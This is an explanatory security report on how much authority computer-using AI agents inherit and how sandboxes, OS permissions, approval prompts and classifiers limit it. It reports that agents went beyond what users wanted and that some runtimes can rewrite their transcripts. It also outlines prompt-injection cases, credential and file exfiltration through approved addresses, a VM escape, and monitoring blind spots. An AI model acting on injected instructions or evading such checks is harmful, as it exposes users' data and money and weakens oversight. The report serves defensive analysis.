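- Helper agents could write outside the project folder exactly when their parent agent could, in all 45 runs.
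- A false date in a file changed no decisions in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. A false time returned by a tool fooled them in all 15 runs. The danger to rules such as "do not deploy before Monday" is therefore narrower than the documents suggested.

Most of the write tools don't detect when someone else changes a file the agent is working on, but this missing check didn't always lead to harm. When the researchers made such changes, their edits survived in all 99 valid runs with the real model, because the model reread the file or added to the end of it. A different model might not do the same.

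The experiments covered specific versions of three products with one model, running without a person at the keyboard. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The researchers chose mechanisms whose enforcement they couldn't determine from the documents, so the share that changed verdict may not apply to the rest of the map. None of the experiments used a mouse or a screen, but the finding about files should still apply to any computer-using agent that has both a file tool and a shell, because the gap comes from where the check is made.

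### Defining actions by their effects

The three pieces of evidence support one rule: define the action layer by effects on resources, not by named tools. Wei and Xiong put it this way: "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences." They would express an agent's authority as a set of effects for one task, fixed before the agent starts. For the expense claim, it might look like this:

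| Kind of effect | What the task permits |
|---|---|
| Data read | This month's receipts and the expense form |
| Data disclosed | Receipts and totals, to the employer's expense site only |
| State changed | One claim, and one new file in a chosen folder |
| Money spent | None |

The attacker's request for the tax return breaks the first two rows, whether the agent would use a click, a file tool or a shell command. The upload to a conversion website breaks the second row, even though no attacker is involved.

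To enforce such a list, something has to connect each tool call to its effects. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which are statements of what a tool can do to protected resources. Let D(a) be the effects that the contract declares for action a, and G the effects that the user has granted. The runtime permits the action only if D(a) ⊆ G. If the contract is truthful, it includes everything the action can really do, so

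E(a, s) ⊆ D(a) ⊆ G

and the real effects stay within the grant. Wei and Xiong prove a result of this kind, on the condition that the contracts are true. A contract also has to be reviewed when the tool changes, or D(a) may describe a version that no longer exists.

*Agenra* (2026) is a language for writing such permissions. The declaration for a "send" tool specifies its effect as sending a message to a particular recipient, and the monitor checks the actual address in each call. Both the user's list and the application's list must permit the effect. If the user allows two messages and the application allows one, the monitor rejects the second. A message to two recipients counts as two, so the agent can't get around the limit by combining messages.

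### The difficulty of listing effects

The obvious objection is that effects are harder to count than tools. A product may have twenty named tools, while a single shell command can do thousands of things, including some its author never considered. The Claude Code case strengthens this objection, because someone writing an effect contract for the connection test could easily have put down "reports whether a computer responds" and forgotten that the test also sends data. The contract would then have contained the same mistake as the list of safe commands.

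Zhu and Wang's reference model pairs 12 families of effects with five interfaces (graphical, command line, API, script and MCP), which gives 60 routes. Their system translates each request into a standard description of its effect, checks that description against the policy and issues a ticket for one specific route. It checks everything again just before the change takes place. An agent that gets approval for a graphical action can't use the ticket on the command line, where the default settings might differ.

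In tests, the system caught all 24 faults that the researchers planted in its coverage of the routes and all 720 that they planted in the translation step. Those results show that it can detect gaps in a declared list. The tests didn't measure whether it can find effects that nobody declared, and Zhu and Wang state that their method doesn't discover them.

A defender can start from the resources. When a reference monitor guards the files, network connections and accounts, nobody has to predict everything a command might do. If a monitor had covered all of Claude Code's outgoing traffic, the connection test could not have sent secrets to an unapproved server, even if nobody knew that the command sent data. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system applies limits of this type to every program that a command in Claude Code's shell starts. The list of protected resources can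 still be incomplete, but it is shorter than a list of everything programs can do and changes less often.

A tool list also relies on assumptions about effects, because calling a command "safe" is a claim about what it does. An effect contract writes the effects down, so a reviewer can dispute them. Where nobody knows what a tool does, the contract can declare the worst case. But the worst case for an unrestricted shell is everything the user's account can do, and a strict policy would then block every command.

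The reply works well for files, programs and network connections on the user's computer. It works less well for websites, where the resource is on someone else's server and the local software can detect only a click. One option is to check the request the browser then sends, which contains an address and usually the submitted data. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ceLLMate, that intercepts these requests. Somebody still has to know what each request means on each site. Where nobody does, it is safest to record a click on a signed-in website as able to cause anything the account can do there.

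## Operating-system permissions the agent inherits

The expense agent can empty a bank account because it works in a browser where the user is signed in to the bank, even though nobody decided to give it that ability. Jones and colleagues list this among the root causes of their code-execution attack, writing that agents "inherit the ambient permissions of the environment they operate in". On an ordinary laptop, those permissions come from four places.

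The oldest control is the **user account**. A desktop program normally runs as the person who started it, and the operating system checks only whether that person may open a file. Under this rule alone, a calculator program could read any file its user can, such as a tax return, even though it doesn't need to.

Per-application grants narrow the permissions an agent inherits. Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to read the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folders, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The consent covers the app rather than a single task, so an agent given access to Downloads to find one receipt can still read the folder a month later.

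Signed-in sessions also let the agent do whatever those websites allow the user to do. Stored credentials, such as saved passwords and access keys, give it access to whatever they unlock, and a stolen credential keeps working after the agent has stopped.

Put together, the agent's reach R is

R = (U ∖ P) ∪ G ∪ S ∪ K

where U is everything the user's account may do on the computer, P is the part of U that the operating system protects app by app, and G is the part of P that the user has opened to this app. S is what the signed-in sites permit, and K is what the credentials within reach unlock. A privacy setting on the laptop mainly changes G. For a task that happens mostly on websites, nearly everything worth protecting is in S.

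An agent can also inherit access that nobody granted to it directly. macOS generally attributes a command's file access to the app that launched the command. Dan Moren's *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Six Colors, 2026) mentions three apps on his laptop that can read the whole disk, including Terminal, the program for typing commands. A coding agent started from that Terminal could read the whole disk too, without appearing in the list of approved apps.

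### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy coined the term "confused deputy" in a 1988 account of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators let it write there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

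The compiler had authority from both its operators and its user. When it tried to open a file, the request did not show whose authority it was using.

| Hardy's compiler | The expense agent |
|---|---|
| The right to write in the system directory | The user's files and signed-in accounts |
| A file name supplied by a customer | A sentence in a stranger's PDF |
| The billing file | The tax return |
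| The system checks the compiler's rights | The laptop and the expense site check the user's rights |

The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler because it may treat any sentence it reads as a request, whereas the compiler treated the customer's text only as a file name.

Hardy's remedy was the **capability**, a handle that names a resource and carries the right to use it. The customer would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. Similarly, when a person picks a file in a sandboxed macOS app's "Open" window, that choice gives the app access to the file. An expense agent could receive its receipts this way, but the user would have to find them first, which is much of the work they wanted to delegate. Capabilities are also hard to apply to clicks, because clicks don't name a resource.

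### Three strong grants on a Mac

**Accessibility** control lets one app read and operate another app's controls. Screen readers, voice-control tools and many agents depend on it. Apple requires the user's permission so that apps can't use it to get around other protections. An older Apple guide, *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*, warns that an app with this permission can also access contacts, calendars and other information.

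**Screen recording** lets an app capture what is on the display. It doesn't let the app open files, but the app can read any document that is on the screen. Combined with accessibility control, it makes denying other permissions much less effective. For example, if the user denies the agent access to the Documents folder but lets it control a word processor that can open files there, the agent can open a tax return in the word processor and read it from the screen. In the formula, permission to control an app adds much of that app's own access to G. Terminal may be the most dangerous app to let the agent control, if Terminal has access to the whole disk.

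**Full Disk Access** exists mainly to let backup programs copy everything. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Apple's warning that some developers were relying on this permission while their users didn't understand how much private data they were exposing, including emails, messages and browsing history. It can also expose people who wrote to the user, and they are not asked for consent.

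Apple made Full Disk Access less dangerous in macOS 27 (Golden Gate). According to *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, the system now keeps its record of privacy permissions where an attacker with Full Disk Access can't alter it. It also shields data folders, but only for a hand-picked set of ordinary apps. One of these is Firefox, whose profile Terminal can no longer access. This matters for agents because a browser profile holds cookies, and someone who copies the right cookie may be able to take over its session.

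### Apple's warning and the macOS 27.3 betas

In October 2026, Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would soon require "very explicit user action", and gave AI agents as one reason. The risk of this level of access grows as agents become more capable and autonomous. Moren compares granting it to giving an agent power of attorney, though he says the analogy is imperfect. He thinks Apple was probably responding to a journalist's report that Meta's Muse agent had access to the journalist's private messages without permission, though it's unclear how that happened.

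The changes arrived on 16 November in the second beta of macOS 27.3. According to Apple's description, reported in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" had until then let an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app.

| | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 betas |
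|---|---|---|
| Control of other apps | One switch for everything | "Accessibility" for assistive tools; "System & App Protection Override" for automation, limited to chosen apps |
| Protected folders | Full Disk Access opens them all | The user can choose individual folders |
| Duration | Until the user withdraws the grant | The user can make the app ask each time |
| Sign that one app is controlling another | None of this kind | A menu bar indicator |

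The new permission screens encourage users to grant narrower access. According to *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), the default button is "Choose Folders", and a user who wants to grant full access has to click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of data separately, turn the access on and enter a password.

The third beta of macOS 27.3 added Private Folders, as *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reported on 4 December. When an app requests access to the folder that holds the user's mail or messages, the prompt shows how many items the folder contains and the date of the oldest. According to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026), the prompt also warns that the app will be able to read, change, delete and export the items, and that access includes future messages. Network and removable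 drives have separate prompts. macOS 27.3 was still in beta in early December, so the details may change before release.

A permission prompt that mentions 40,000 emails going back to 2011 is much more informative than one that mentions "data". For an agent, though, a warning that access includes future messages may matter more than the count, because an attacker's email is likely to arrive after the user has clicked "Allow".

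The changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that received Full Disk Access in September still has it. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that Apple is letting known apps keep their old behavior for now, even if they lack the special entitlement that backup and assistive apps can request.

Folder permissions have no read-only option either. Tsai wants one both as a user and as a developer of Mac software. The expense agent only needs to read receipts, but permission to open their folder also lets it delete them.

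Tsai also complains that in the second beta, an app couldn't specify which folders it needed or check which ones it had received. The user had to use the app's instructions to work out which folders it needed. Pandey describes Private Folders as letting apps request particular folders, which would address part of the complaint.

The menu bar indicator has already annoyed testers, who can't dismiss it. Someone who uses a window manager will see it all day and may well have stopped noticing it by the time an agent triggers it.

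The most important limit for computer-using agents is that the new settings treat a browser as one app. They can give an agent access to Mail without Messages, but they can't give it access to the expense site without the bank when both are open in the same browser.

### Windows and Android

In a Windows preview that began in late 2025, Microsoft instead ran agents under their own accounts, separate from the user's, in a parallel desktop session called an "agent workspace". The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. An agent account could get access to a short list of personal folders, such as Documents and Downloads, but not to the rest of the user's profile. One of Microsoft's stated aims was to let people distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

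This design shrinks U in the formula because the agent starts with a new account's rights instead of the user's. It also starts without the user's browser sessions, so the user has to sign in again inside the workspace before the agent can file an expense claim. The agent then has the same rights on the expense site as the user.

On Android, each app normally runs under its own system-level user ID and can't read another app's private files, so an agent inherits much less. The main way around this separation is an accessibility service, which the user switches on in the settings. Depending on its declared capabilities, the service can read the contents of other apps' windows and perform taps and swipes in them.

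The user turns on an Android accessibility service for the whole device, not for individual apps. Developers of other apps can restrict what the service can access. A banking app, for example, can block screenshots of its windows, and since Android 14 it can hide sensitive controls from any service that doesn't declare itself an accessibility tool. This gives some control to the developers, who understand their own apps best, but it protects only the apps whose developers use it.

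| | Whose rights the agent starts with | What the user opens to it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS 27.3 betas | The user's | Apps and protected folders | All signed-in sites in a permitted browser |
| Windows agent workspace | A separate account's | Chosen personal folders | Any site where the user signs in inside the workspace |
| Android accessibility service | The agent app's own | Windows and gestures across the device | Every app that doesn't protect itself |

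### Acting as the user or as a separate principal

A **principal** is a party to whom a system assigns rights and responsibility. Most computer-using agents act as the user, but Windows treats the agent as a separate principal, at least on the local machine.

An agent that acts as the user can work on nearly every website today, without an employer creating a separate account for it or a bank adding support for agents. The arrangement also seems fair in one respect, since the user chose to delegate the task and should answer for it.

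When an agent uses an employee's account and a claim turns out to be false, the employer's log names the employee, whether the employee or the agent submitted it. The agent's own records may not settle who did, because some runtimes can rewrite their transcripts. The employer also cannot give the agent a lower spending limit than the employee, or block the agent without blocking the employee.

A separate account solves those problems but creates others. Someone has to give it access to the mailbox, set its permissions on each site and close it when the work ends. If it stays open after that, attackers can still steal it. A separate identity also doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem. In Hardy's example, the problem arose because the compiler had its own authority, separate from its user's.

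Many online services already offer a middle way through tokens, which are pieces of data that give a program limited access to an account without the password. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging such tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the service can't tell the program from the user, while under delegation the token identifies both. A token for the expense claim could allow one new claim, expire after an hour and be tied to a single session.

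| Arrangement | What the employer's log could record | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User's session | The employee submitted a claim | End the employee's session |
| Separate account | The expense agent submitted a claim | Disable the agent's account |
| Delegated token | The expense agent submitted a claim for the employee, in a particular session | Revoke that session's token |

Delegated tokens look like the best of the three options where a service offers them, because they keep the user responsible while still identifying the agent. But agents tend to operate the screen on sites that don't offer these tokens, where the cookie gives the agent all of the employee's rights.

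A token also limits what the agent can do, regardless of the agent's purpose. For example, a token that allows a single claim allows it whether the claim is honest or false.

### Tying permission to purpose

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, an operating-system service intended to make an agent's permissions depend on its task. It checks each action against what the user asked for and the current state of the computer.

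CSAgent treats every API call, command and interaction with a control as a function:

F = ⟨desc, sec_level, I, P⟩

Here desc describes the function in words, and sec_level is normal, conditional or dangerous. Reading the time is normal. Sending an email is conditional, because it's safe only in some circumstances. Resetting the system is dangerous and needs special handling, such as user confirmation. I is the set of intents, or purposes for which a user might want the function, plus a fallback for requests that match none of them. P assigns a policy to each intent.

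A policy is a set of rules, and each rule has the form ⟨ctx_id, constraint, guidance⟩. It names a fact about the current situation, a condition which that fact must meet, and a hint to provide if it doesn't. The service keeps the current facts in a context vector CV. It allows function F under intent i only if

∀ rule ∈ P(i): validate(rule.constraint, CV) = true

so a single failed rule is enough to stop the action. Gong and colleagues give the example of deleting a file:

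| Intent | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and old enough |
| Delete a particular file | The user mentioned it explicitly, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Tidy up a collection | The files are confirmed duplicates or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

For the expense claim, the function "attach a file" might have the intent "submit expenses", with rules that the file must be in the downloads folder and the destination must be the employer's site.

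The work is divided between the time when developers build an app and the time when an agent uses it:

1. During development, a language model reads the documentation for each command or API. Graphical apps rarely have such documentation, so for these the model reads the source code and finds what runs when someone presses each control.
2. The model predicts the likely intents and drafts the rules, which developers can correct.
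3. When the user makes a request, a second model extracts the intents and details such as a recipient's name. The agent starts planning at the same time, which hides some of the delay.
4. Before each action, the service finds the matching policy and tests its rules. For a click, it looks up which element is at those coordinates.
5. If a rule fails, the service asks the user to decide or gives the agent a hint about what to do instead.

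Other systems have a model write a new policy for each request. Gong and colleagues tested the consistency of this approach by repeatedly generating policies for the same functions. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, the policies had an average similarity of only about 0.76, where 1 is identical. They were similar in structure (0.91) but much less so in meaning (0.60). CSAgent's rules also come from a model, so they could be just as wrong, but everyone gets the same rules, and a developer who finds a mistake can fix it once.

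Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on three existing benchmarks, one each for agents that use commands, APIs and graphical Android apps. It blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to the running time on average and reduced the agents' usefulness by 9.33%. The protection justifies the slowdown and lost usefulness for an agent with access to a bank account, but it might not for an agent that only sorts photos.

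The result depends on Gong and colleagues' assumptions that the user's instructions are benign and that the operating system, the legitimate apps and the agent's own framework work correctly. In Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt, an employee unknowingly pasted in an attacker's request. CSAgent would have treated the attacker's purpose as the user's and looked up the policy for it. A model also selects the intent, so a mistake there can lead CSAgent to enforce the wrong rules even when its enforcement works correctly.

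Websites are also difficult to cover, because the prototype's analysis of graphical apps starts from Android source code. The buttons in the expense claim belong to an employer's website, so somebody would have to write a policy for that site and keep it up to date. An attacker can also stay within the rules, since a forged receipt in the downloads folder satisfies both conditions suggested above.

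Gong and colleagues accept that complete and correct policies are about as realistic as bug-free software. They propose improving the rules from experience, partly by treating a user's override of a block as a sign that the policy may be too strict. But they warn that people who face too many prompts approve them without thinking. Developers reviewing the overrides would have to notice the unthinking ones, which would otherwise count as evidence for loosening the rules.

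### A permission inventory for the expense claim

Let N be the authority the task needs. The excess authority is then R ∖ N, everything the agent can reach but the task does not need. The inventory below assumes that the agent works in the user's regular browser on macOS 27.2, and that the user has turned on both the combined control switch and Full Disk Access for the agent's app.

| Permission | Needed | Granted | Excess |
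|---|---|---|---|
| Control of apps | The browser and a PDF viewer | Every app | Messages, Contacts, Terminal and the rest |
| Screen recording | The windows of those two apps | The whole display | Notifications and other open windows |
| Files | Read the receipts, save one new file | Read and change every protected folder the user can | The tax return, stored messages, the right to delete |
| Mailbox | Read this month's receipts | The whole account | Years of mail, the right to send and delete |
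| Expense site | Submit one claim | Whatever the employee can do there | Earlier claims, account settings |
| Other signed-in sites | None | The bank, the online shop and others | All of it |
| Stored credentials | None beyond the current sign-ins | Any in files the agent can read | All of them |
| Duration | One session | Until the user withdraws the grants | Every day after the claim |

An inventory of inherited permissions should record both what the settings display and what the agent can do in a test, because the settings can be wrong. Tsai still hears from customers who add an app to the Full Disk Access list and then don't see it there.

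With macOS 27.3, the user could narrow the access listed in the rows for apps, files, stored credentials and duration, but they would have to withdraw the old grants, which the update leaves in place. The three rows for online accounts wouldn't change. A separate browser profile, signed in only to the mailbox and the expense site, would remove the agent's access to the bank and the shop. If the agent could use the mail service's API instead of its website, a read-only token would remove its right to send and delete mail. Only the employer can offer a narrower role on the expense site.

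Even if the user and the employer did all of this and no excess permissions remained, the agent would still have to open PDFs from strangers and submit a claim in the employee's name. That is enough authority for an attacker to get a false claim submitted by sending a fake receipt.

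## Sandboxes, approval prompts and other software around the agent

Developers can limit what an agent reaches by placing software between it and the computer, such as a sandbox, a prompt for user approval, or a proxy that relays network traffic and can block some of it. They can do this without waiting for Apple, a bank or an employer to offer narrower permissions. This software has its own inputs and privileges, so it adds to the attack surface as well as narrowing it.

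Suppose a sandbox keeps the expense agent's shell commands away from the user's tax return. It closes several routes, but it also brings a settings file, a proxy and a service that shares the receipts folder. Let B be the items that the new software closes and A the items it adds. Each of the three sums in Manadhata and colleagues' measure then shrinks only if

Σ der(b) for all b in B > Σ der(a) for all a in A

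A is usually the smaller set, but its items can have high damage potential because they control what everything else may do. Someone who can rewrite the sandbox's settings can restore any access the sandbox blocked. In its May 2026 account of its own products, Anthropic reports that the standard components held up and that the flaws were in the software it built around them.

### Three ways to enclose an agent

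That account compares three arrangements. The claude.ai website runs code in a temporary container on a server. Claude Code combines a sandbox on the user's computer with approval prompts. The first version of Claude Cowork used a **virtual machine**, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs inside the real one. The "loop" in the table is the part of the runtime that sends the context to the model and acts on its replies. The model itself runs on remote servers in all three arrangements.

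| | Server container | Local sandbox with approval | Local virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Anthropic's servers | The user's computer, outside the sandbox | Inside the virtual machine |
| Code execution | A container that lasts for one session | Inside the sandbox | Inside the virtual machine |
| Credentials | Those on the user's computer stay out of reach | On the same computer, where commands can read most files | In the computer's keychain; the virtual machine gets a token for one session |
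| MCP servers | Remote only | Remote, or local and outside the sandbox | Remote, or local and inside the virtual machine |
| What a failure can damage | The container | The project folder, plus anything the user approves | The folders the user has shared |

The container is the safest for the user and the least useful. It couldn't save the expense claim to the user's disk. Anthropic put most of its work on the container into protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

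Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required approval before the agent could change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox, which lets commands write only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. An agent needs both limits because, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, one with open network access could send out secret keys, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

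Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide for Claude Code users, says the sandbox encloses only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools rely on permission rules instead, and computer use takes place on the user's real desktop. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. The agent can also ask the user to let a blocked command run outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both exceptions.

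Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on their approval. Cowork's virtual machine had access only to the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder. The agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so no process outside it was authorized to grant an exception.

### Moving the loop out of the virtual machine

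Running all of Cowork inside a virtual machine made it fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the user's operating system and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it updated, and some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer.

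Anthropic describes the security impact of moving the loop as minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and addresses that the agent's code can reach. This is true of code, but file reads and writes, web fetches and local MCP servers now run directly on the user's device, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Permission checks in the app restrict them to the connected folders and approved addresses. The file and web tools keep working when the virtual machine is unavailable, so they don't depend on it for their limits.

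A mistake in those checks could now expose any file that the operating system lets the app open, whereas under the old arrangement the agent would still have been confined to the shared folders. The permission checks are now part of the trusted computing base, and they are the kind of custom software that Anthropic found to be the weakest. Local MCP servers are treated like any other program the user installs, and Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which ones to allow.

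By October 2026, Cowork sessions ran in the cloud by default. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an Anthropic employee's explanation that users disliked how the local virtual machine drained the battery, took up disk space and slowed their computers, and that work stopped when they closed the laptop. In cloud sessions, the loop and the code share a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sign-in tokens for connectors never enter that sandbox, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure.

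The agent can still reach the user's computer, however. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, local files, local MCP servers, the user's Chrome browser and computer use all go through the desktop app even when the session runs on a server. An agent filing the expense claim this way would run its code on a server but click in the user's own signed-in browser. An analyst has to count the connection between server and laptop as part of the attack surface, and the desktop app as part of the trusted computing base.

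*Claude Cowork pouvait sortir de sa machine virtuelle sur Mac* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported in July that security researchers had shown that an agent in a local Cowork session could escape its virtual machine and reach any file on the Mac. It also reported that Anthropic responded by changing the default execution mode instead of fixing the flaw.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

Anthropic's account also describes failures in which the protective software worked as intended, but its developers had drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

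Three of the security failures happened before Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a folder. A software project can carry its own settings, including commands that run automatically. Anthropic had made the prompt the trust boundary, but in the most direct case, Claude Code read these settings at startup, before showing the prompt. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's code without having agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now processes a project's settings only after the user accepts the folder.

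In the emailed-prompt exercise, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The boundary was between the user and outside content, and the attacker's instructions came through the user. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so unless someone had blocked the folder with the credentials, the network limit would have had to stop the transfer. The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise, because staff shared it on Slack to discuss it and some of the company's own agents read Slack. When staff realized this, they added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

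An outside researcher found that files could leak from Cowork through an address it was supposed to use. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed connections to them. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was approved.

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as a grant of every function available there. If D is the list and F(d) is the set of functions at address d, then the agent's real network permission is

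⋃ F(d) for all d in D

For the expense claim, even a list that allowed only the mail service and the expense site would do little to keep the tax return on the laptop, because the agent could use the mail service to send any file to anyone.

Anthropic's repair narrows F(d) for Anthropic's own address. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic had to put this check on the user's side because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. Anthropic can't do the same for every site a user might approve, because the repair depends on knowing what the service does with each request. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that approving a broad address, such as a large code-hosting site,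 can allow data to leak.

Cowork's virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection software, which many companies run to monitor the programs on each machine for signs of an attack. The software registers the virtual machine as a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it. It can't monitor cloud sessions either, since they run elsewhere. Administrators can retrieve event logs instead, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The logs may also reveal little, because if a hostile tool result has led the agent to send data out, the transfer is recorded as an ordinary authorized request.

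### The user as a component

An approval prompt makes the user part of the protection around the agent. The user reads a description of an action and approves or rejects it, with some rate of error, as with any other check.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% a few months later. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how many of the requests should have been refused. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people click without reading, although it is often taken as proof.

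A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, without saying which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. (Approving it did nothing.)

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| All testers | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) |
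| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Anthropic's automatic classifier, same commands | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the usual explanation, approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the coding tool Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

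The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a company's database might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, since it was replacing the prompts with the classifier. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but that may reflect disagreement about how to do the work more than attention to danger.

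Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, or whether employees read the remaining prompts more carefully. The testers' results suggest that fewer prompts help, but only up to the 17% they managed when fresh.

Users can also relax the permission checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more, which suggests that they supervise the work as a whole instead of each step. An analysis that lists "human approval" as a safeguard should say which of these users it applies to.

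On individual and team plans, Claude Code has by default sent most of these decisions to the classifier since August 2026. The classifier is a language model that takes as input the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It isn't given the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so text hidden in a receipt can't reach it directly.

Like other protective software, the classifier can fail. In the March tests, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic has since added categories of action, such as sending secrets to an outside address, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user says. Such rules target requests like the emailed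 prompt.

In the tester study, adding human review to the classifier would have blocked only six more commands, for a total of 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems. The study doesn't contradict that advice, because its testers were working through routine prompts.

### Three boundaries and four assistants

Anthropic's account covers the products of one company. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine, take requests through chat apps and gain new abilities from "skills" that other people write. The best known, OpenClaw, had more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities within about five months of its release.

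Like Li and colleagues, they compare the agent to an operating system, but they cast the model as an untrusted user instead of the processor, so the runtime must control its requests as a kernel would. They then identify three boundaries:

- The network boundary separates the outside world from the assistant. A gateway guards it by deciding whose messages get in.
- The kernel boundary separates the runtime from the things the model can use directly, such as tools and session logs.
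- The file-system boundary separates the runtime from the host computer.

In many of these assistants, the loop, tools, memory and file access all run at the same level of trust, so often no independent mechanism enforces the kernel boundary. Li and colleagues found much the same in other agents.

To test this, Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks on each assistant. The attacker could send the assistant messages or supply a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. A monitor in the host's kernel recorded what happened, so the result didn't depend on what the assistant reported. OpenClaw represents assistants that put features first. IronClaw is a security-focused alternative, Nanobot is a deliberately small one, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective enclosure. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied.

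| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of the host and the assistant's own code | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
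| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it was meant for. The three assistants that used it resisted 13 of 15, while OpenClaw, which doesn't use it by default, resisted none.

NemoClaw's sandbox protected most of the host, but every attack between users, skills and memory succeeded because those attacks take place entirely inside the sandbox. It blocked visits to arbitrary web addresses, but an attacker could still make the assistant send unwanted messages to other people through its chat service. As with Cowork's uploads, approving the chat service meant approving everything the assistant could do through it.

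Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's result to its focus on security and smaller set of features. But the same number of attacks succeeded against Nanobot, even though more attacks applied to it. Nanobot isn't a security product, but the researchers had switched on its optional sandbox, as its documentation recommends. The other three ran with near-default settings. Someone who installed Nanobot without reading the documentation would be less protected than the table suggests.

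The choice of model also matters more than the paper's conclusion implies. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on IronClaw fell only from seven to six, which supports the argument that the weakness is in the software. But on OpenClaw they fell from 16 to five, so a cautious model can make a large difference when the software enforces almost nothing. The researchers didn't rework the attacks for GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than five times on OpenClaw.

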